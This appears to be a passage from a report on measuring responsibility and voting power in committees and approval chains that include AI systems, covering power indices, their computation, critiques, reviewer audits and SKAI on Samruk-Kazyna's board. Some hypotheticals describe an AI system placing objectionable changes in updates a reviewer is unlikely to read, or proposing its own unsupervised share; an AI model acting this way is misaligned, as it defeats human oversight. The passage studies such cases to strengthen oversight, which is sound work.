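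In one example, a car accident leaves three victims, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can help one victim, so any three bystanders can save everyone, and each has a forward responsibility of 1/4. Suppose the first and third bystanders help, the second and fourth don't, and a victim dies. The fourth bystander gets a backward responsibility of 1 because she knew that her help would save the last victim. The second gets 0 because even if she had helped, she could not have been sure that everyone would be saved.

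This version takes account of what people knew. Another version, causal responsibility, depends only on whether different behaviour would have changed the outcome, given how everyone else would have acted. Suppose only the first bystander helps, and the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third then scores 2/3, because helping would have saved both remaining victims, one through the fourth bystander's response. The second and fourth score 1/6 each, because they could have saved both victims only by both helping.

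*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) applies backward responsibility to software failures. The method fixes every choice on the recorded path to a failure, except those of the coalition being tested. The coalition wins if it could have avoided the failure by choosing differently. The method also needs an assumption about states that the recorded path never reached. The optimistic version assumes that choices in those states would have been made to avoid the failure, and the pessimistic version assumes that choices in the ones outside the coalition would have been made to cause it.

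This assumption can determine whether someone who did nothing gets a share of the blame. In the 2024 work on actors, Rebeca fits a window with ordinary glass, although she could have used rock-proof glass. Ada breaks it with a rock, and Julia could have thrown one too but didn't. In the pessimistic version, Rebeca scores 2/3, and Ada and Julia score 1/6 each, because Julia might have broken the window if Ada hadn't. In the optimistic version, only states on the recorded path can score, so Julia would get nothing. The optimistic version seems fairer for assigning blame, but the pessimistic one is more useful for preventing another breakage.

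Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, let the outcomes of actions depend on chance. Two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow, and each can brake or not. Braking fails to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. To measure responsibility, Mu and Najib assume that a coalition's members act as they actually did, while everyone else does their best to prevent the crash.

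Suppose neither vehicle brakes, so a crash is certain. If only the second had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6. If only the first had braked, it would have been 0.2, and if both had, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first vehicle's responsibility is therefore 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first vehicle's score is higher because its brakes were more likely to work. The scores sum to 0.88 because braking could have reduced the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12 at most.

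We can use the same numbers to calculate each vehicle's ability to avoid a crash. By braking, the first can guarantee no crash with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.4, and both together with probability 0.88. The ability scores are also 0.64 and 0.24, but they don't depend on what the vehicles did. The table also shows the results of Mu and Najib's formula for the other cases.

| What happened | Probability of a crash | First vehicle's responsibility | Second vehicle's responsibility | Ability scores |
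|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither braked | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 and 0.24 |
| Only the second braked | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.64 and 0.24 |
| Only the first braked | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 and 0.24 |
| Both braked | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 and 0.24 |

Ability and responsibility agree only in the first row, where both vehicles did the worst they could. A human supervisor who always intervenes correctly would likewise have no responsibility for the accidents that still happen, despite having a lot of power to prevent accidents. An organisation that estimated its supervisors' power from their share of the blame for past accidents would get the wrong answer.

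Past accidents can still provide some evidence about ability. Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that a coalition can prevent an outcome if and only if every possible course of events leading to it includes a point at which the coalition knew enough to make sure of avoiding it. The result assumes that no participant forgets what they saw or did, and that coalition members share what they know. So if there was no point at which the human staff could have made sure of avoiding an accident, that one accident proves that they can't guarantee to prevent accidents of that kind. Avoidable accidents, however many there are, don't prove that the staff can prevent them all, because the next one may happen in a way that nobody has yet seen.

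## Computing the score when there are many participants

To calculate a score, we check whether each coalition can force the outcome, then count the swings. On a committee, the check only requires adding up votes, but in a process with many steps it can require working out the best play against an adversary. Counting becomes slow because each new participant doubles the number of coalitions. Twenty participants can form about a million coalitions, and 50 can form about 10¹⁵. At a million coalitions per second, a computer would take more than 35 years to check every coalition of the 50 participants.

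The formula for the Shapley–Shubik index groups joining orders by coalition, so the index can be computed from the same list of swings as the Banzhaf measure, without going through every order. With 20 participants, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

Marino and colleagues timed both indices on their model of table football with two teams, raising the number of players from 6 to 20 in steps of two. The indices' running time grew exponentially and reached tens of seconds on a MacBook Pro M4. Usability, their simpler measure of how many steps each agent can take part in, took about a second throughout. Their program went through every coalition, which an analyst can often avoid, so they are too pessimistic in concluding that the voting indices are unsuitable for real workflows, which tend to be much larger.

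### Why exact scores can be hard to compute

In some counting problems, each candidate is quick to check, but there are so many that checking them all takes too long. The class of such problems is called #P ("sharp P"), and a #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in it. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, but nobody has found one.

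Computing either index is #P-complete for weighted votes. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, credit this result to Prasad and Kelly for the Banzhaf measure and to Deng and Papadimitriou for the Shapley–Shubik index. They prove that it is also hard to tell which of two weighted votes gives a participant more power. Checking whether a new rule gives human reviewers more power can therefore be hard even when exact scores aren't needed.

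Ågotnes and colleagues found that computing the indices is also #P-complete for their games, in which a coalition wins if its members guarantee the goal by following a set of rules. Mascle and colleagues separate three questions for goals about a whole course of events, and the answers depend on the kind of goal.

| Goal | Does a given coalition win? | Does a participant have any swing? | What is the exact score? |
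|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a certain state, or return to it forever | Quick to decide | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| For at least one of several tasks, keep doing it forever and fail only finitely often | NP-complete | One level above NP | One level above #P |
| Any combination of conditions on what happens infinitely often | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Computable in polynomial space |
| Anything that linear temporal logic can express | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time |

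A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, though finding it may take a long time. "One level above" means the problem would still be as hard as NP or #P even if a computer could answer any NP question instantly. PSPACE problems need only moderate memory but may take exponential time. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which is 256 when k is 3 and over four billion when k is 5.

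In the first row, deciding whether a coalition wins is quick, and counting takes most of the time. In the last row, deciding whether even one coalition wins can take so long that going through all the coalitions adds little by comparison. Most goals in the oversight of AI systems are simple. "The system shuts down" belongs in the first row, and Mascle and colleagues note that goals such as "no unapproved update ever goes live" are equally hard. The rows give worst-case results, and many real structures have features that make the counting easy.

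### Grouping identical participants

Participants are interchangeable if swapping them doesn't change which coalitions win. To tell whether a coalition wins, we then need to know only how many members it has from each group of interchangeable participants. For example, 10 interchangeable human reviewers and 1,000 interchangeable AI systems can form about 10³⁰⁴ coalitions, but there are only 11 × 1,001 = 11,011 possible combinations of human and AI counts.

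Once we know which make-ups win, we count the coalitions with each make-up. Under the example committee's human-consent rule, H1 has a swing when the others in favour are two AI seats (3 coalitions), all three AI seats (1 coalition), or H2 and one AI seat (3 coalitions). The total is 7 swings, as before.

Grouping would have saved Marino and colleagues most of their work, since players in the same zone of the same team are interchangeable. Two teams of ten in the formations 2–5–3 and 4–3–3 can form 1,048,576 coalitions, but only 5,760 if we count just how many players come from each zone of each team. Grouping is especially useful when it takes a long time to check whether a coalition wins.

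Seats with equal votes aren't always interchangeable. If A1 also carries out the committee's decisions, for example, it can't be grouped with A2 and A3. Grouping also differs from treating AI seats as a bloc, because interchangeable seats can still vote differently.

Removing participants known to have no swings also helps. Each removal halves the number of coalitions and leaves the other scores unchanged. If about 25 or fewer participants remain and coalitions are quick to check, a computer can check every coalition.

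### Exact counting for weighted votes

For a weighted vote, we can count coalitions by their total votes instead of listing them. Under the human-consent rule, each human has three votes, each AI seat has two, and a proposal needs seven. A1 has a swing when the other members in favour have five or six votes between them. To count these cases, we add the other members one at a time and record how many coalitions have each total.

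| Members included so far | 0 votes | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes | 6 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1, H2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H1, H2, A2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| H1, H2, A2, A3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Each new member can stay out of a coalition or join it and add their votes. When we include A3, for example, the coalitions with 5 votes are the two that already had 5 and the two that had 3 before A3 joined. The last row shows that A1 has 4 + 1 = 5 swings, the same number as before. For the Shapley–Shubik index, we also have to record how many members each coalition has, because a swing's weight depends on that number.

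This method is called dynamic programming. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, report that the best earlier version takes on the order of nq steps to find everyone's Banzhaf measure and n²q steps for the Shapley–Shubik index, where n is the number of participants and q is the quota. With 100 participants and a quota of 5,000, that is about 500,000 steps for the Banzhaf measure and 50 million for the Shapley–Shubik index, while there are about 10³⁰ coalitions.

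Kakimura and Terai's own method is faster for large games, at about n + q log q and nq log q steps. It builds one table for all the participants, then removes a given participant from the table by reversing the step that added them. Participants with equal votes have equal scores, so only one of them needs this calculation.

Dynamic programming doesn't contradict the hardness results, because its running time grows with the size of the quota. It is quick when members have a few hundred votes each, but it may be impractical for a company whose shareholders have billions of votes.

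### Sampling for other games

When no weighted vote describes the game and there are too many coalitions to check, we can estimate a score from a random sample. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) forms each sample coalition by tossing a coin for every other participant, then tests whether the participant being scored has a swing. The share of samples with a swing estimates the Banzhaf measure. For the Shapley–Shubik index, we draw random joining orders instead.

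A general bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of samples:

Samples = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so 18,445 random coalitions are enough. The sample size for one participant's estimate doesn't depend on how many participants there are, but making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. To have 95 per cent confidence in the estimates for 50 participants together, we can divide δ by 50, which raises the sample size to 38,005 for each participant.

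Bachrach and colleagues' estimates were usually much more accurate in simulations than the bound guarantees. They also prove that no method that learns about a game only by testing coalitions can do much better in general.

Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, compared sampled and exact scores for 18 EU member states under a rule with three thresholds. The largest difference between the normalised indices was 0.00033, for Hungary, which confirms that sampling works. But they averaged 20 runs, and the formula requires 26,492 samples per country in each run at the accuracy they chose. Exact counting would have been quicker, because each country has only 131,072 coalitions of the others to check, compared with about 530,000 samples per country over the 20 runs.

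Sampling can also create false differences. Germany, France, Britain and Italy all have an exact score of 0.09560, but their sampled scores ranged from 0.09532 to 0.09588. An analyst shouldn't rank participants whose estimates differ by less than the margin of error.

### When a sample misses a human's power

The guarantee limits the absolute error, so a small positive score can be estimated as zero. Suppose a plant shuts down if the chief engineer orders it, or if a night guard and all 15 AI monitors do. The guard has a swing in only one of the 65,536 coalitions of the others, the one with every monitor and without the engineer. A sample of 18,445 coalitions has about a 75 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the guard's estimated score is 0. The true score is 0.000015, so the error is still within the guaranteed limit.

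That one coalition may matter a lot in practice. If the monitors run the same model and all respond to the same danger, then whenever the engineer hasn't ordered a shutdown, the guard decides whether the plant shuts down. Treating the monitors as a bloc would raise the guard's Banzhaf measure to 1/4.

Sampling joining orders would almost certainly have revealed the guard's power even with separate monitors. The guard's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/272, because the guard makes the swing whenever the engineer joins last and the guard joins just before. A sample of 18,445 orders would include about 68 such orders.

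A participant with no swings in the sample therefore shouldn't get a score of zero. If a participant has no swings in k random coalitions, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its Banzhaf measure is below about 3/k, which is 0.00016 here. A single swing proves that a participant has some power, so an analyst should also deliberately test unusual coalitions, such as all the AI systems without any senior staff.

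Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that no fast method can always approximate the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Such a method would have to distinguish a tiny score from zero.

### Estimates from neural networks

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, trained neural networks to predict both indices from a description of the game. They tested groups of 10, 20 and 50 agents, with 200,000 games in each dataset. Each game had a list of rules that gave a coalition points for including some agents and excluding others. The games aren't always simple games, since adding an agent can lower a coalition's value.

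The networks' average errors were low on games like those in their training data. Changing how the rules were scored raised the average error by at most 0.004 in the main tests. The networks did worse on groups of an unfamiliar size, and on one type of data the error for groups of 10 differed by as much as a factor of ten. A low average error may also be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because many agents in these games had scores close to zero.

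Kempinski and Kachman report that training a network took 8 minutes, while calculating the indices by sampling took 15 minutes for the dataset with 10 agents and 50 minutes for the one with 50. But the networks were trained on those sampled scores, so sampling and training together take longer than sampling alone. A network saves time only if it then scores many more games. The sampled scores came from 10,000 random coalitions per game. Ten agents can form only 1,024 coalitions, so computing exact scores would have taken less work for the smallest games.

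A trained network could help designers compare thousands of similar structures and choose a few for closer study. It is a poor way to assess one important structure, because the reported errors are averages over many games and the error in any single score could be larger.

### Checks on the calculation

Several quick checks can reveal a mistake:

- The Shapley–Shubik shares sum to 1 if the outcome can happen and can also fail to happen. Otherwise they are all 0.
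- A participant without swings scores 0.
- Interchangeable participants have the same score.
- In a weighted vote, a participant with more votes never scores lower than one with fewer.
- The participants' swing counts are either all even or all odd, and match the number of winning coalitions in this respect.

The last check is useful for the Banzhaf measure because its scores have no fixed total. A participant's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include them minus the number that don't, so they have the same parity as the total number of winning coalitions. Under the human-consent rule, for example, there are 15 winning coalitions, and the members have 7, 7, 5, 5 and 5 swings, all odd.

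Shapley–Shubik shares must sum to 1, so adding them up can reveal even a small error. Two of the formulas that Kakimura and Terai print for the index start counting one vote too low, although the formula their method uses is correct. The misprinted range would give A1 a swing when the others have 4 votes, even though A1's two votes would bring the total only to 6. Each human would then score 3/10 and each AI seat 1/5, for a total of 1.2.

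If an analyst uses the same random orders for every participant, the estimated shares sum to 1 however few orders there are, because each order has exactly one pivotal participant. Checking that the shares sum to 1 therefore doesn't test the accuracy of the sample.

Definitions of the Banzhaf measure differ in scale, so a program's scaling is worth checking. Marino and colleagues use the undivided number of swings, and Kakimura and Terai divide by 2ⁿ rather than the usual 2ⁿ⁻¹, which halves every score. A game in which one participant decides alone provides a check, because that participant should score 1 under the usual scaling.

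## Checking the score against how people and AI systems behave

A correctly calculated score can still be misleading, because people may not use the power that a rule gives them. Suppose a software update goes live only if an AI system recommends it and a human reviewer signs it. Either can block an update but needs the other to approve one, so each scores 1/2 on both indices. But if the reviewer has signed the last 1,000 recommendations, many people would doubt that she has as much power as the AI system. Researchers have argued about such cases since the 1990s, mostly in connection with the European Union.

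### What critics say the indices miss

Many scholars had used power indices to estimate each government's influence in the EU's Council of Ministers. *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1996) argued that these estimates give no information about real decisions because they ignore what governments want.

Garrett and Tsebelis give the example of a council of seven governments with one vote each, in which a proposal needs five votes. The governments are numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. There are 21 possible groups of five, and an index that treats them all alike gives each government 1/7. But Garrett and Tsebelis argue that governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never win as a group of exactly five. Any change that suits both 4 and 6 also suits 5, whose position lies between theirs, and nobody can stop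 5 from voting for it.

A coalition of exactly five must therefore be an unbroken stretch of the line, which leaves only 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three coalitions, 2 and 6 to two, and 1 and 7 to one, so their scores become 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. On this view, the usual indices overrate governments with extreme positions, such as the United Kingdom's, and underrate those nearer the centre, such as the Dutch and Belgian governments.

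Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that this argument restricts who can vote yes together but not who can vote no together. If each government votes for whichever is closer to its own position, the proposal or the status quo, all the yes votes lie on one side of a dividing point and all the no votes on the other. That rules out the coalition 2–6, since 1 and 7 would have to vote no from opposite ends. Counting the two remaining coalitions in the same way gives 1/5 each to governments 3, 4 and 5 and 1/10 each to the others. The central governments still score higher, but the scores depend on how we model the vote. Positions also vary between issues. Felsenthal and Machover note that Britain and Spain might be at opposite ends on fishing and close together on something else.

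Garrett and Tsebelis also object that indices leave out agenda setting, the ability to make proposals that others find hard to amend. They consider this ability at least as important as a veto. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they conclude that no index, however sophisticated, can account for such strategic features of a procedure.

### What the rules alone confer

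Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, agree that the standard indices don't measure the current influence of known voters on known issues. In 1995, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each in the Council, which gave them equal a priori power, the part of their power that comes from the voting rule. Nobody intended this to make them equally influential, since influence also depends on diplomatic skill and on how much a government cares about an issue. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without making them equally successful.

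A priori power is the right measure for someone designing a rule. Governments and alliances change, so a rule that fits today's preferences may soon be unfair. Similarly, a company that gives votes to AI reviewers may replace the models within months but keep the rule for years.

A priori power is also a benchmark. If we calculate actual power by the same method but add information about behaviour, the difference between the two scores shows how much the behaviour matters. Felsenthal and Machover therefore want any theory of actual power to give the a priori score when no such information is available.

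They also make the bolder claim that treating all combinations of votes as equally likely gives the best available estimate of actual power for the distant future, where nobody yet knows which issues will arise or who will side with whom. Garrett and Tsebelis criticise this way of modelling uncertainty in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999). The claim is especially doubtful for committees where the same AI model fills several seats, because those seats will probably vote alike.

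Still, an index that ignores preferences can match real influence. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Dennis Leech of companies with a few very large shareholders and a great many small ones. The Banzhaf index of the large shareholders matched experts' judgement of their real power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

### Getting one's way without having power

In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed an index that takes both preferences and procedures into account. It works out what a procedure would produce if everyone acted strategically, for many combinations of preferences. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2002), in *The Strategic Power Index*, define it as:

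Ψᵢ = 1 − Δᵢ / Δ_d

Here Δᵢ is the average distance between the outcome and what participant i wants, and Δ_d is the same distance for a dummy. A participant who always gets exactly what they want scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

Felsenthal and Machover prove that this index is a constant multiple of the Banzhaf measure if the possible outcomes are arranged symmetrically and everyone's wishes are random and independent. They count this in the index's favour. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, object that the index measures success, which may come from luck. In one of their examples, a group of boys votes on its leader's suggestions for the afternoon. The leader's little brother has no vote but often wants what the leader wants, so he gets his way more often than the boys who can vote. The index therefore ranks him above them.

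Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answer a similar objection by saying they didn't design the formula for preferences linked in this way. That defence doesn't help with AI systems, because developers train them to match people's preferences. People with no say over a well-trained system would be in the little brother's position and could score close to 1.

A large share of a prize can be an equally misleading sign of power. In *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, Görlach and Motz (2023) imagine two players and a cake. Nine times out of ten, the first player gets the whole cake by chance. Otherwise the second player proposes to keep all of it, and the first accepts because refusing would gain them nothing. The first player can expect 90 per cent of the cake, but the result would be the same even if they wanted to give it all away. Görlach and Motz therefore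 give them a bargaining power of 0.

### Power as the effect of a change

Napel and Widgrén suggest measuring power by changing what one participant wants or does and seeing how much the outcome changes. In a given situation, participant i's power is:

Dᵢ = change in the outcome / change in what i wants or does

To get a score that covers many situations, we average these values, weighting each by its probability P:

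μᵢ = Σ P(situation) × Dᵢ(situation)

In a yes-or-no vote, Dᵢ is 1 if the participant is decisive and 0 if not, so Straffin's two voting models again give the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index. An analyst can also use probabilities estimated from real votes.

Suppose three people each name the number of hours an AI system may run unsupervised, and they adopt the middle number. One wants 4 hours and another wants 8. If the third wants 6, the result is 6, and raising that wish to 6.5 also raises the result by half an hour, so D is 1. If the third wants 2, the result is 4, and raising that wish to 2.5 doesn't change it, so D is 0. When all three wishes are independent and follow the same distribution, each person is in the middle a third of the time, so each has an average power of 1/3.

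Napel and Widgrén also use this method to measure the power of an agenda setter. We can restate their example with an AI system that proposes what share of its work it may do without supervision, from 0 to 1. The current share is 0. Five people vote on the proposal but cannot amend it, and it needs four votes to pass. Each person prefers whichever share is closer to their own ideal, so someone whose ideal is 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6.

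Because one person's refusal can't block a proposal, the AI system has to satisfy the second most cautious person. If that person's ideal is 0.3 and the AI system wants 0.8, it proposes 0.6. If the person's ideal rose to 0.31, the proposal would rise to 0.62, so that person has a power of 2 and the AI system has none. If the person's ideal is 0.5 instead, the AI system can propose the 0.8 it wants. It then has a power of 1, and a small change in anyone else's ideal doesn't affect the proposal.

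The table gives the averages when everyone's ideals are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It also shows two Banzhaf calculations for the same structure.

| Method | AI system | Each person |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure, counting only the five voters | – | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf measure, counting the AI system as a sixth participant with a veto | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| Napel and Widgrén's average | 0.625 | 0.15 |

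The first row leaves out the AI system because it has no vote. The second row follows Felsenthal and Machover's reply to the critics, that one can combine several simple games to describe a complicated procedure. It includes the rule that nothing passes without the AI system's proposal, but gives the system only one and a half times as much power as each person. By the third method, the system has more than four times as much power as each person, because it also chooses what to propose. A table of winning coalitions can therefore miss much of an agenda setter's power, as the critics said, but they were wrong that no measure could capture it. If the five people acted together, they would have a power of 0.75, slightly more than the AI system.

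Measuring power by only small changes in preferences can miss influence, as an example from Görlach and Motz shows. Two people must agree on a number. The first wants 1, the second wants 2, and the number will be 2.5 if they don't agree. The first makes a single offer, and the second will accept 1.5 but nothing lower, so the first offers 1.5. If the first person wanted 1.1, the offer would still be 1.5, so the small change gives them a power of 0 even though their offer moved the result from 2.5 to 1.5. Görlach and Motz consider larger changes in preferences and give each person 0.5. Napel and Widgrén's approach also allows larger changes, so the example is a reason to choose the size of the change carefully rather than abandon the approach.

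### Should preferences count at all?

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that a measure of power must not depend on preferences. They reasoned that power is an ability to affect outcomes, and that people have an ability whether or not they use it, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Power should therefore depend on the rules and the available strategies.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that other people's preferences help determine what a person can achieve. A dictator's oil money buys fewer engineering parts and chemicals if foreign governments suspect him of wanting weapons. They also point out that solubility comes in degrees. Measuring a degree of power requires combining many situations, and they think situations that could never arise should get no weight.

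Their other reply is that there is no clear point at which a person stops being unwilling and becomes unable. Braham and Holler would say that someone with a severe phobia of lifts can't take the lift, while someone who always climbs the stairs for exercise can. Napel and Widgrén answer that strong dislike shades into phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the law as from one in chains, because that fear was "as strong a restraint as any of iron".

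Basteck and Lojkine suggest a compromise that takes everyone else's preferences as given but varies those of the person whose power we are measuring. The person's own wishes then can't raise or lower their score, but the score still reflects the opposition they would face.

This compromise works better for a legislature than for a test of human control. Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, it would credit an operator with power that lasts only while the AI system's preferences favor obeying. To find out what people can enforce, we should follow Braham and Holler on this point and assume that the AI system could do anything its technical means allow.

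### The reviewer who never refuses

Braham and Holler's view implies that the reviewer with 1,000 signatures has kept all her power. If she refuses the next update, it won't go live, whatever she has done before.

But a right to refuse any update is of little use to someone who doesn't know which ones she would want to stop. If she has 30 seconds for each update, or sees only a summary that the AI system wrote, she may be unable to tell a flawed update from a sound one.

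Both arguments are correct, because they correspond to the two kinds of change that Napel and Widgrén consider. If we change what the reviewer does, from signing to refusing, the outcome changes, so her power is 1. If we change what she wants, the outcome may stay the same. Suppose she didn't care about security flaws before and now wants to keep them out. If she can't recognise them, she will sign the same updates as before, so her power over security flaws is 0.

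A simple way to measure this second kind of power is to compare how she treats flawed and sound updates when she is trying to tell them apart:

Power to screen = share of flawed updates refused − share of sound updates refused

A reviewer who refuses 70 per cent of flawed updates and 5 per cent of sound ones scores 0.65. A reviewer who refuses a random 10 per cent of all updates scores 0, and so does one who refuses everything, even though refusing everything blocks every flawed update. The power to screen should therefore appear alongside the veto score.

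We can't tell from her record alone which description fits her. If one update in 10,000 is flawed, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 was, and she was probably right to sign them all. If one in 200 is flawed, we expect about five among the 1,000, and she almost certainly signed at least one.

An unbroken record of approvals can even be a sign that the people approving have power. In the example of the AI system that proposes its own unsupervised share of work, every proposal passes because the system never asks for a larger share than four people will accept, which is often much less than it wants. A reviewer could likewise have a strong influence without ever refusing anything, if the AI system anticipates the reviewer's standards.

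A reasonable rule for measuring enforcement power is to subtract only the limits that the reviewer couldn't remove by deciding to refuse. She could decide to stop agreeing out of habit, but that wouldn't give her more time or information. Penalties are harder to classify, because a reviewer who would lose her job for delaying updates is free to refuse in one sense but is restrained in much the way Hume described. In that case, an analyst should report the score both with and without her ability to refuse.

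### Tests with real decisions

The most direct test is to add updates with known flaws to the reviewer's normal work, without telling her or the AI system which they are. If she signs all of 60 such updates, we can be 95 per cent confident that she catches fewer than about 5 per cent of flaws of that kind. The tester can then give her similar updates with plenty of time and a warning that some are flawed. If she now finds most of the flaws, she was short of time or wasn't paying attention. If she still misses them, she needs better information or training. Counting how often she overrides the AI system in ordinary work is much less informative, because a reviewer who refuses 2 per cent of updates might be catching every flaw or choosing at random.

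It's also worth working out how many decisions people have time for. Suppose the AI system recommends 400 updates a day and the reviewer needs five minutes for each. In eight hours she can read 96, or 24 per cent. For these updates, she and the AI system each have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. If the rest go live without her signature, the AI system decides them alone, and the averages are:

Reviewer: 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.76 × 0 = 0.12

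AI system: 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.76 × 1 = 0.88

If unread updates have to wait instead, nobody can make them go live that day, and the reviewer and the AI system both average 0.12. Even 0.12 is too high for the reviewer if the system can predict which updates she will read, because it could put anything she might object to in the updates she won't read. If she chooses which updates to read at random after the system has made its recommendations, every update has a 24 per cent chance of being read.

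A committee's voting records show how often each member was actually decisive. Suppose the example committee has made 200 decisions under the human-consent rule. The table shows how the four members other than H1 voted.

| Votes in favour, apart from H1's | Decisions | Could H1 change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| H2 and all three AI seats | 130 | No |
| All three AI seats | 10 | Yes |
| H2 and two AI seats | 14 | No |
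| Two AI seats | 6 | Yes |
| H2 and one AI seat | 4 | Yes |
| One AI seat | 6 | No |
| None | 30 | No |

H1 was decisive in 20 of the 200 decisions, or 10 per cent. The Banzhaf measure of 7/16, which treats votes as coin tosses, implies about 88. In fact, the AI seats voted yes 78 per cent of the time on average, and H2 did so 74 per cent of the time. If their votes were independent, these rates would make H1 decisive about 62 times, which is still too many. The actual number is much lower because the members usually vote the same way. An analyst should therefore estimate how often each combination of votes occurs, not just how often each member votes yes.

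The two humans together had far more influence than H1's 10 per cent suggests. They could have changed the result whenever at least one AI seat voted yes, which happened in 170 of the 200 decisions. Görlach and Motz found a similar pattern when they fitted a model of the EU's legislative procedure to the decisions that the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council took on proposals between 2009 and 2019. The Parliament had the most individual influence. The Commission and the Council often wanted the same thing, so either one's veto usually made the other's redundant. But together they had far more influence than the Parliament, partly because they were more satisfied with the existing laws and so had more use for a veto.

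An estimate based on past votes should also be tested on new ones. If the pattern in the table continues, H1 should be decisive in about 10 of the next 100 decisions, and anything from 3 to 17 would be consistent with chance. A result of 30 would mean that members had changed how they vote, perhaps because the operator had replaced one of the AI models. The record also shows how H1 voted in the ten decisions where all three AI seats were in favour and H2 was against, when a no from H1 would have stopped the proposal. If H1 voted yes all ten times, the humans never used their joint veto against the three AI seats, though they still had it.

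Voting records don't show who shaped the proposals, so the analyst also has to find out who writes them, who decides which ones reach a vote, and whether members can amend them. If an AI system drafts the proposals, the committee can have a person draft a random sample of them instead. A large difference between what the committee approves from the AI system and from the person would mean that the drafter has power that the votes don't show. To find out whether the AI system anticipates members' objections, the committee can announce a stricter standard for some types of proposal and see whether the system's drafts change before anyone votes.

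## Scoring actual boards and approval rules that include AI

For an actual committee, unlike an invented one, finding out who votes and how much each vote counts can take much longer than calculating the scores. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has had an AI system on its board since September 2025, and official documents describe its role inconsistently.

### The AI member of Samruk-Kazyna's board

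The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, controls many of Kazakhstan's largest companies, including the national railway, the electricity grid and the main oil, gas and uranium producers. In October 2025 it presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). Its announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. SKAI is based on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

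SKAI has sat on the board with either six or seven humans. It joined on 26 September 2025, the day after an assistant to the president left. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, shows that another official from the president's office took the empty seat on 20 December and lost it in March 2026. The next one joined on 24 April 2026, according to *Board of Directors* in the fund's sustainability report.

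These vacancies explain why the documents give different numbers. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a May notice from the stock exchange KASE, says the board has "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is one of them. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter in a 2026 draft document for listing the national railway company in Hong Kong, lists six humans: the prime minister as chair, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors. That matches the board during the gap in the spring.

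The number may have changed again since. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that investigators detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November and that Zhenis Kassymbek replaced him on 1 December. The chief executive normally sits on the board, but the government has to elect the board's members. The main scores below are for the full board of seven humans and SKAI.

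The documents disagree more seriously about SKAI's vote. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the government's account of SKAI's first meeting, mentions that SKAI has voting rights and can generate decisions on each agenda item. Fergana News also reported that SKAI would decide on equal terms with the other members. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first board meeting, but that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful.

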